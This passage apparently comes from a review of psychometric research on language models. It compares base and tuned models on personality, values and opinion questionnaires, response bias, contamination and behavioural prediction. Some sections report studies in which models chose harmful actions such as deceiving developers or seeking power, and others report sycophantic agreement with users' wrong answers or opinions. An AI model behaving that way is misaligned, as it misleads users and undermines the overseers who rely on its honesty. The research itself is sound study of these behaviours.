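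The base models also took TRAIT, again with a prompt saying that they were AI systems. Models trained on positive documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than those trained on the ordinary or negative data. The Big Five scores barely differed. In one caption, the model with the lowest dark-triad scores is listed as having filtered data and *negative* documents, which conflicts with the text and is probably a labelling error. A small share of documents about AI behaviour could thus change the answers to questions about harm without changing the model's personality in general.

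The filtered model chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one but scored higher on the dark traits. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its TRAIT answers were closer to chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because filtering moved the model's score on the harmful-action test away from the 50% expected by chance. TRAIT and the harmful-action test evidently measure different things.

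Training before post-training can also create a profile that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned an invented word during midtraining. It scored low on all three dark traits by default, but it scored near the top of TRAIT's scale when the system prompt contained the word. The word also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness and raised extraversion and neuroticism.

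Tice and colleagues then gave their four models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. This removed most of the differences in dark-triad scores, but more of the differences in harmful choices remained. When the system prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining data still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model with positive documents chose it 9% of the time. This may be because the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, which resemble TRAIT's questions about revenge and manipulation more closely than they resemble decisions about deceiving developers or seeking power.

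## Do values questionnaires show the same change?

Researchers use opinion polls as well as values questionnaires to study the values that language models express. In a poll, respondents give their views on particular issues. An advantage of polls is that polling organisations publish people's answers by age, income, party and so on, so researchers can check which group a model's answers resemble.

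### Whose opinions?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and read the probability of each option letter. If W is the distance that probability has to travel along a question's N ordered options to turn the model's distribution into the group's, the agreement on that question is

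$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

and the group's score is the average over all questions. The base models agreed most with moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic respondents, and OpenAI's tuned models with liberal, well-educated and wealthy ones. The table compares the base GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study:

| Group | GPT-3 (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
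|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model's answers agree less than the base model's with those of every group in the table, including liberals. The "shift" towards liberal and wealthy people means that agreement fell least for those groups.

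Agreement fell overall because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while the members of any real group disagree. Suppose a share p of a group chooses the more popular of two options. A model that always picks that option is at a distance of 1 − p from the group, and a model that splits its probability evenly is at a distance of p − 0.5. The second model is therefore closer to the group whenever p is below 0.75.

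AI21's tuned model answered much like the company's base models, so tuning may not always produce a liberal lean. But Santurkar and colleagues note that one of those base models may already have had some instruction tuning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose census experiment found that base models answer nearly uniformly after averaging over option orders, also reanalysed the same Pew polls. They found that a model's agreement with a group depended mostly on how close the group's own answers were to uniform. This follows from the distances above, since a model that splits its probability evenly will seem to agree most with the most divided group. The most divided groups by income, ideology and religion were the poor, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, which were also the groups that the base models had seemed to represent. Widowed people and people over 65 gave the answers furthest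 from uniform in their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had found that all the models represented them poorly.

This explanation is convincing for the base models but less complete for the tuned ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that the liberal shift "could be an artifact of systematic biases", meaning the effects of option order and labels. However, in their results before averaging over option orders, three large tuned Llama models did not follow the pattern. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they permuted the options, and that text-davinci-003's answers were close to the most popular answers among liberals and moderates. The tuned model's lean is therefore probably real. The base model's apparent moderation is not good evidence of any opinion, so tuning seems to have introduced views where there were few, more than it replaced existing ones.

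### Consistent because undecided?

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models were more consistent than their tuned versions. This seems to contradict the results from personality tests, but a model with few opinions can still look consistent. They had GPT-4 write yes/no questions on more than 300 topics, along with paraphrases and translations. The questions on euthanasia included whether it is morally acceptable and whether legalising it could lead to a slippery slope. They recoded each answer as supporting or opposing the topic, much as psychologists score reverse-keyed items, and shuffled the answer options.

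They then measured how much a model's answers varied between questions on the same topic. On this measure, 0 means the same distribution every time, and the maximum is about 0.46. The figures are for American topics in English:

| Respondent | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (tuned) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
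| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The human figure is somewhat inflated because people answered yes or no, while the models' answers were probabilities that could shift slightly. Base models were also mostly steadier across paraphrases. Llama 3 may be an exception, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about it.

The measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two answer distributions P and Q is

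$$D(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

where H is the entropy, or how evenly a distribution is spread. Moore and colleagues extend this to several questions by finding a central distribution and averaging how far each answer is from it. Two invented models show what the divergence rewards:

| | P(support), question 1 | P(support), question 2 | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
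| Undecided model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Supportive model | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The undecided model switches sides between the questions but counts as more consistent than the model that supports the topic both times. Moore and colleagues' measure doesn't require a model to have an opinion, so a model that answered every question 50/50 would get a perfect score. They wanted the measure to separate a model that is equally unsure every time from one that is confident in opposite answers, and it does this well.

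Cronbach's alpha, by contrast, depends on consistent differences between respondents. If a base model stays near 50/50 whoever it is answering as, its answers hardly diverge, but alpha is also low because the respondents don't differ meaningfully. Moore and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the very low alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found in base models.

Tuned models give more definite answers, so they have more chances to contradict themselves. Llama 3 Instruct had an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. "Yes" is the supportive answer to all four women's rights questions, so a tendency to answer "yes" would look like consistent support. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned models were also consistent on income inequality. One of the questions on that topic asks whether the current level is acceptable, so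 answering "yes" to all of them would be inconsistent.

### Schwartz's values before and after tuning

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 21 models keep the same value priorities across conversations. Each model first had a short conversation with a copy of itself playing a user, about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. It then answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, with every item asked separately after the same conversation. The researchers ranked the ten values by score and correlated the rankings from different conversations. The correlation is high only if the model keeps rating the same values above the others, and it is about 0 if the differences between its scores are random.

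Without a persona, every tuned model had a more stable ranking than its base version. The correlation was 0.17 for Llama 2 70B, 0.47 for its chat version, and 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. But Qwen 72B, a base model, scored 0.73, well above the Llama 2 chat model, so a fairly stable order of values can exist before a model becomes an assistant. Some of the stability may come from the answer format. Each repetition seems to have kept the same option order for all five conversations, so a preference for certain positions could have led a model to give similar answers in each.

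Kovač and colleagues had the models play characters from Tolkien's books or real people, and checked whether, for example, the same characters always valued tradition most. Tuning had no clear effect on this consistency. They suggest that training a model to avoid unwanted behaviour makes it worse at playing villains. Tuning may therefore make a model's default profile more stable without making the model better at keeping other people's profiles distinct.

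Song and colleagues gave the same 40 items to four matched pairs of base and tuned models and calculated how much of the variation in item scores was explained by the value each item targets. Sorting the items into ten values at random would explain 23% on average. The targeted value explained 42% in the base models and 61% in the tuned ones, and the figure rose in all four pairs. The base models therefore already distinguished between values to some extent.

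On the researchers' rewritten items, where the value is harder to recognise, the share was 45% both before and after tuning. This suggests that tuning mostly strengthened the models' reaction to obvious references to values, such as helping others. The evidence is limited, because all four pairs would show a smaller effect on the rewritten items by chance one time in 16. The BFI showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so the result may not apply to personality items.

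Tuned models scored higher than base models on prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. A general tendency to agree could explain some of this, but not the rise in share from 42% to 61%, because adding the same amount to every item would not change that share.

*RoleConflictBench* (2025) found a similar narrowing in situations where two social roles make competing demands. In conflicts involving work, OLMo 2 favoured security in 55% of cases as a base model, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% in the final version. The base model gave considerable weight to conformity, while more heavily tuned models mostly favoured benevolence, security and universalism. But power, stimulation and hedonism were missing from every model's priorities, including the base model's, so tuning can't be the only reason that assistants seldom endorse them.

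### When do the values change?

Most of OLMo 2's change on security came with supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found the same in a more detailed study of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Because the models answered in free text, this method avoids the problems of option order.

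The two fine-tuning datasets had very different effects, although neither was meant to teach values. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral reply barely changed, and that of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. These changes matched the stances in the data, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca texts were supportive.

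Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with standard datasets then changes little, but in their own results support on climate change rose by 0.20 with one preference-training method and by 0.27 with another, more than Alpaca raised support on immigration. They think the effect is generally smaller because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differ mainly in style. When they made pairs of replies with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, still had almost no effect. Preference training can therefore change a model's values, depending on the data and the method. This fits the TRAIT results for Tulu 2 and Zephyr, where preference training made little difference to one model and a noticeable difference to the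 other.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and fine-tuned three base models on paraphrases of some of them. They made eleven versions of the data, with the first group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100%. Any imbalance in the training data became larger in the models' answers. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, more than 70% of the model's partisan answers matched the Democratic majority.

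Liu and colleagues found the same pattern using the full distributions, so it does not come only from recording the most probable answer. Recording only that answer should exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because an answer with a probability of 70% is then recorded every time. The pattern was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The models' answers also moved towards the favoured group, though by less, on questions the training data did not cover. The models had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, perhaps which kind of person to answer as.

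The researchers then tried to undo these leanings in Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the partisan preference, whatever the model's initial leaning. DPO on balanced data left it mostly in place, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become neutral. This helps explain why a profile from fine-tuning often survives later stages of training. It also suggests how a modest imbalance in the example replies could become a marked political lean like text-davinci-003's, but researchers can't check this because OpenAI's training data are not public.

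### How closely do values follow personality scores?

On Schwartz's questionnaire, the change resembles the one in personality scores. Tuned models rank the values more consistently and rate prosocial ones higher. A liberal lean is a less predictable result of tuning than a high agreeableness score. Most people agree that it is better to be kind than unkind, so very different training sets can push agreeableness in the same direction. People agree much less about immigration, and the direction in which models' opinions on it shifted depended on the fine-tuning data.

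These conclusions still rest on few matched pairs. Kovač and colleagues cover more models than the other studies, but those models date from early 2024 or before. Song and colleagues have four pairs, and the OLMo 2 results come from one model family. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B under changes of framing and pressure, and calls this comparison preliminary. The studies of training stages have better controls, but they use opinion questions instead of Schwartz's portraits. Liu and colleagues also first had to fine-tune the models to answer with an option number, so their comparisons start after the step from base to tuned model.

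A more direct test would give the portraits to every saved checkpoint of a fully open model, from the end of pretraining to the final assistant. It would need to present the options in both orders and score each value relative to the others. The results could show whether post-training preserves the ranking of values that some base models already have or replaces it.

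## Are the stable answers a trait or a habit of answering?

Tuned models answer personality and values questionnaires more steadily than most base models. A trait could explain this, since an outgoing respondent agrees with "is talkative" and disagrees with "tends to be quiet" every time. A habit of choosing 4 for every statement would also produce steady answers. Researchers need reverse-keyed items, such as "tends to be quiet" in a measure of extraversion, to tell the two apart.

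### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) write respondent i's answer to item j as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where m is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The keying $k_j$ is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore moves the raw answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. A positive bias is a tendency to agree, and a negative one a tendency to disagree.

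Let F be the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. Apart from noise, F equals θ + b and R equals 2m − θ + b, which gives the estimates

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of an extraversion scale and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, with answers from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is barely more extraverted than the midpoint, but it tends to agree with items keyed in either direction. Because of this habit, it would look outgoing to a researcher who used only the forward-keyed items, with a score of 4.2, and reserved to one who used only the reverse-keyed items, with a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

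If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The hypothetical model would score 3.2 on a balanced scale and 3.8 on a scale with the same share of reverse-keyed items as the BFI's openness scale. It would score 4.2 on a scale with no reverse-keyed items, such as the SD-3's Machiavellianism scale.

This method cannot detect a habit of choosing the midpoint, and neither can reversing the answer options. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their model also does not account for a preference for extreme answers.

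In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues had earlier found that tuned models often agree with opposite statements, such as that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. They gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. After reverse-scoring, they subtracted each model's average on the reverse-keyed items from its average on the forward-keyed ones. This difference, the "agree bias", is twice b in the equation above.

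Among about a million people who took the test online, the average agree bias was close to zero. The bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models (b values of 0.3 and 0.75). GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible, because human raters may prefer models that agree with them. Other evidence makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In Tjuatja and colleagues' experiment, the base Llama 2 models reacted more strongly than the chat models to wording that invites agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied a different kind of agreement, where a model accepts a wrong answer stated in the prompt. It measured the effect of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The ten strongest heads had almost identical effects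 in Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version. Some of the mechanism for this kind of agreement therefore exists before post-training, though it may not be what produces the answers to questionnaires.

### How do 56 tuned models differ?

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models, including 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models. They asked each item in a new conversation at temperature 0, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

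They then correlated F with R across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R. It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items also agree more with the reverse-keyed ones.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
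| 56 tuned models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

If trait and bias are independent and noise is small, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where ρ is the correlation in the table. Bias therefore accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models and 9 to 16% of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations are still between 0.55 and 0.74, which would put the share at about 78 to 87%.

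Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training is not the main cause of the bias, because training models to please users should push them all towards agreement. But developers use different data and methods, which could push their models in different directions. Only a comparison of matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models could show how much bias post-training adds or removes.

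The bias was slightly smaller in larger open models, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models did better, matching the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and showing about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Even the proprietary models look consistently more biased than people when compared with the average of all the human answers, the paper's other benchmark. That comparison is harsh because averaging over thousands of people cancels out both noise and individual biases in opposite directions.

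### Why does reliability depend on the keying?

A shared bias also makes the items of a scale look as if they measured the same thing. In Meyer and colleagues' model, the scores on two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2$. For two items with opposite keying, it is $\sigma_\theta^2-\sigma_b^2$, because reverse-scoring turns the bias around. On a long scale with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average covariance is about

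$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

The bias adds its full variance when p is 0 and nothing when p is 0.5.

To test this, the researchers added 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and choices between gambles, to the five IPIP-NEO scales. They summarised reliability by the average correlation between items, which, unlike alpha, does not automatically rise with the length of a scale. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation for the models was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally indicate a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation was almost zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

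Across the 29 measures, those with a larger share of reverse-keyed items tended to have lower average correlations between items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, which included reversing the option order, reading probabilities instead of generated answers, and showing the earlier items. Some of the risk measures are far from ordinary personality tests, but the result is a strong reason to distrust a high alpha on a scale like Machiavellianism. As a precaution, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reverse-keys about half of the rating items in its pool, compared with 16 of the 44 items in the BFI.

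Several of Serapio-García and colleagues' tuned models nevertheless had alphas above 0.9 on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO, and agreement bias alone cannot explain those. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. Imagine simulated respondents who differ only in how strongly they agree with everything. Most of the bias cancels out of their total scores, which vary only as much as the remaining 33 − 27 = 6 items would together. If each item has a variance of 1, alpha is

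$$\frac{60}{59}\left(1-\frac{60}{6^2}\right) \approx -0.68$$

Random noise in the answers would bring alpha closer to zero but could not make it clearly positive. The most uneven scale in the IPIP-NEO has 36 items keyed one way and 24 the other, and even there alpha could reach only about 0.59 if every item reacted equally to the bias. The answers from models with alphas above 0.9 must therefore have depended on what the statements meant.

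The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the answers one model gave when assigned different biographies, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models without biographies. A tuned model can play many characters coherently and still differ from other models mainly in how readily it agrees.

Playing a character coherently also doesn't require having the traits. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models a real student's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the same student's answers to six others. They repeated this for 272 Taiwanese students and 14 base and tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The larger models reproduced the pattern of which scales go together in people, and most of them exaggerated it. The table shows how the correlations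 between scales compared with those in the human data, where 1 means the same size. The last column uses predictions that the researchers extracted from the model's internal activations with a regression:

| Model | In the model's answers | In its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, tuned | 1.53 | 1.77 |

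Base and tuned models differed much less in their activations than in their answers. This suggests that the base models had most of the information about the student but used it less when choosing an answer. A control with synthetic data showed that the regression itself inflates the figures in the last column, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

Hsu and colleagues' other internal measure did differ between base and tuned models. For each of 16 subscales, they found the direction in which the activations move when the described person scores high instead of low. The similarities between these directions matched the correlations between subscales in humans fairly well in the tuned Qwen 14B (0.66) but hardly at all in its base version (0.13). Post-training may therefore reorganise how a model represents traits, though the researchers did not show that these directions produce the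 answers.

A high alpha under persona prompts also doesn't mean that the items have the same structure as in people. Sühr and colleagues had their three models answer a 60-item version of the BFI as 100 different people. Average alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, but none of the models' answers showed the five separate traits the test was designed to measure. A simple model with one factor per trait fitted GPT-4's answers about as poorly as it fitted people's. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts brought the fit close to an acceptable level for people but made it much worse for GPT-4. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr and colleagues compare using such tests on language models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

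### What if all tuned models share a profile?

Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't say whether post-training makes answers depend more on traits or on bias. They also decomposed the differences between models, which reveals little about what the models have in common.

Suppose tuned models' true agreeableness averages 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models, and their response bias has a standard deviation of 0.3. Bias then accounts for 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, of the variance between models, even though nearly all of them are clearly agreeable. Zierahn and colleagues' finding that models account for only 3% of the variance in scores is also consistent with the models having similar profiles.

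For the same reason, Meyer and colleagues' argument that social desirability can't be the source of the pattern is weaker than it looks. They say it would appear as differences in the trait, which is true if some models favour socially desirable answers much more than others do. But if post-training gives all the models a similar preference for such answers, it moves the average trait score without adding differences between models.

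Meyer and colleagues report that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits. This is evidence against the whole panel sharing a strong profile, and is more relevant to the effect of tuning than the 81 to 90% figure. However, many of the models were small, and five always gave the same answer. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tested whether personality scores change with the situation, found low to moderate neuroticism in every system under neutral conditions. A general tendency to agree is again a poor explanation for low neuroticism.

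Differences between models can also depend on what is being rated. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten tuned models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, exciting or moral a word is. With five ratings per word, they could separate a model's general tendency to give high or low numbers from its reactions to particular words.

These individual reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on the other scales also predicted its unusual ratings on a given scale better than other models' unusual ratings did. Models therefore differ in stable ways that response bias can't explain. These may not be differences in character, since a model could rate a word as more feminine than other models do because it learned different associations.

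Researchers could find out what post-training changes by estimating trait and bias separately for each model in a matched pair. If tuning taught the model a profile, the trait estimates should move away from the midpoint in a consistent direction. If it changed only the habit of answering, the bias estimate should change and the trait estimates should stay about the same.

### Does tuning only make the answers narrower?

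Tuned models may also answer more consistently because post-training narrows their output, without giving them new preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which base models produced more varied text than tuned ones, and raising the temperature could not restore the lost variety. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models already gave very similar answers to the same prompt after supervised fine-tuning. With certain prompts, base models converged on the same preferred outputs, which suggests that tuning amplifies tendencies already present in the base model.

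Narrowing the distribution of answers can also make a profile look more favourable. Suppose a base model rates a desirable item from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. The average answer is 3.45 and the standard deviation is 1.28. If training raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1, the average rises to 4.07 and the standard deviation falls to 0.77. The model now seems to have a much clearer character, although its most probable answer is still 4.

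This kind of sharpening could explain some of the lower variability and higher scores in *The Personality Illusion*, which sampled answers at random. It is a poor explanation for the rise in alpha that Serapio-García and colleagues found, because they recorded the most probable option, which sharpening doesn't change. TRAIT also counts only the most probable option, and psychopathy scores on it still fell after tuning. In both tests, post-training must have changed which options were most probable.

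*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies similar reasoning to predictions of human behaviour. If tuning only made a model more certain, its most probable prediction should be right at least as often as the base model's. But the paper finds that base models predict people's behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen models.

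Models can also use too little of the answer scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models answered 68 workplace questions in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The answers within one simulated questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people, and answers to items meant to measure the same trait agreed too closely. Telling the models to avoid such habits, or showing them real people's answers, did not close the gap. A respondent who uses only part of the answer scale can seem very consistent even when the answers contain little information about a trait.

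### Have the models learned the questionnaires?

The BFI, the PVQ and the SD-3 appear in many papers and on many websites, so they are probably in models' pretraining data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how much 21 models had learned about these three questionnaires and one on moral values.

The models rarely reproduced items word for word, partly because some refused to. When the researchers hid the most important word of an item, the models supplied it 41% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. The models were much better at identifying which trait or value an item measures, averaging 0.95 out of 1 on a metric that combines precision and recall.

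The models could also choose answers that produced a requested score. The researchers gave them an item and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible) and asked for the answer that would produce it. On the BFI, the 21 models missed the target by 0.35 points on average, and GPT-5 made no errors. Always choosing the midpoint of a five-point scale would miss by 1.33 points on average.

Han and colleagues interpret all of this as contamination from the training data, but models could do much of it without remembering the questionnaire, because the wording of most items shows what they measure and which answer would raise the score. The hidden-word test is better evidence of memory, at least for GPT-5, because many different words could complete an item sensibly. The researchers would have needed newly written items as a control to separate memory from understanding. The experiment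 shows that models can produce a requested score, but not that they shift their answers toward a good score by default.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found little sign that remembering questionnaire items affects how well models imitate other people. The models they tested could recall at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and those that recalled more did not answer more like the real employees. But the questionnaires were in Lithuanian, so the models had probably seen them less often than the BFI.

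Familiarity alone also probably doesn't explain the difference between base and tuned models, because most exposure to published questionnaires would occur in the pretraining they share. Post-training could still teach a model to use that knowledge, for instance by recognising a personality test and answering as a good assistant would. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that tuning had less effect on answers to values items after the researchers rewrote the items to hide the value being tested.

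### How steady are tuned models?

If tuned models had a fixed trait, rephrasing a statement or reordering the items should make little difference to their scores. Repeating a test under the same conditions usually produces very similar scores. *PTCBENCH* found minimal variation over five repetitions, but scores changed when the prompt described a different place or event. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing an assigned character rated themselves nearly the same after 18 turns of conversation as after 6. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) changed the items and prompts of tests on sexism, racism and morality, and found only moderate reliability in 17 models.

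In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied tuned models on the BFI and the SD-3 in more detail. In the main experiment, each model answered the items one by one in a single conversation, and did this again for each of 250 random item orders. The temperature was 0, so any change in an answer came from the order and the model's own earlier replies.

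Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability and conclude that current models may be unable to behave consistently. But a model that answers an item with 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% already has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the nine items of a scale varied independently by that much, the scale score's standard deviation would be only 0.1, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 between people on the BFI. The items may not vary independently, though, because an early answer can influence many later ones.

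Small models were much less consistent. Seeing their earlier answers made models below 50 billion parameters more variable and larger models more consistent. A large model may use its earlier answers as a description of the character it is playing. If so, part of its consistency comes from the conversation and would disappear if each item were asked in a separate conversation.

The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. These made the answers of the larger models more variable than reordering alone did, but had no clear effect on the smaller ones. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01, which its test could not produce with only one observation for each of the four larger models. The analysis presumably counted items as separate observations, so the result is weak evidence about whether other large models would react in the same way.

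Larger models also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may explain some of their steadiness, because answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. The answers were no steadier when items about human experiences were replaced with statements suited to a language model, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue".

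Letting models reason before answering usually made their answers less consistent across item orders, even though most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more certain of each answer. The researchers had to use a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning, so the reasoning differed from run to run, and a model could put nearly all its probability on one answer in one run and choose another in the next.

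## Do the scores predict what models do?

In people, a trait earns its name partly by predicting behaviour. If people who called themselves organised missed as many deadlines as everyone else, psychologists would have little reason to think that their questionnaire measured conscientiousness. But the link is looser than everyday talk about personality suggests. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours that rarely exceed 0.20 in people. If both measures are normally distributed, someone above average on the trait is also above average on the behaviour with probability

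$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is only 56% for a correlation of 0.20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 66%. These are the figures to compare language models with, not perfect agreement.

### Cards, confidence and flattery

The second part of *The Personality Illusion* tested 12 tuned models on behavioural tasks. Six were the small models from the paper's matched pairs, and six were larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the risk-taking task, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards win points and bad ones lose them. In the implicit bias task, it paired names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". In the honesty task, it answered factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and rated its confidence twice, which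 showed whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the rating stayed the same on review. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion and could change its answer.

The researchers then tested whether Big Five and self-regulation scores predicted task results in the same direction as in people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the scores had nothing to do with behaviour, so there was probably some relation. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the human direction, close to the 50% expected by chance.

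Larger models did somewhat better. The links between scores and behavior ran in the same direction as in people in 43 to 50% of cases for small Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the last figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models, at least one would reach that threshold by luck about a quarter of the time.

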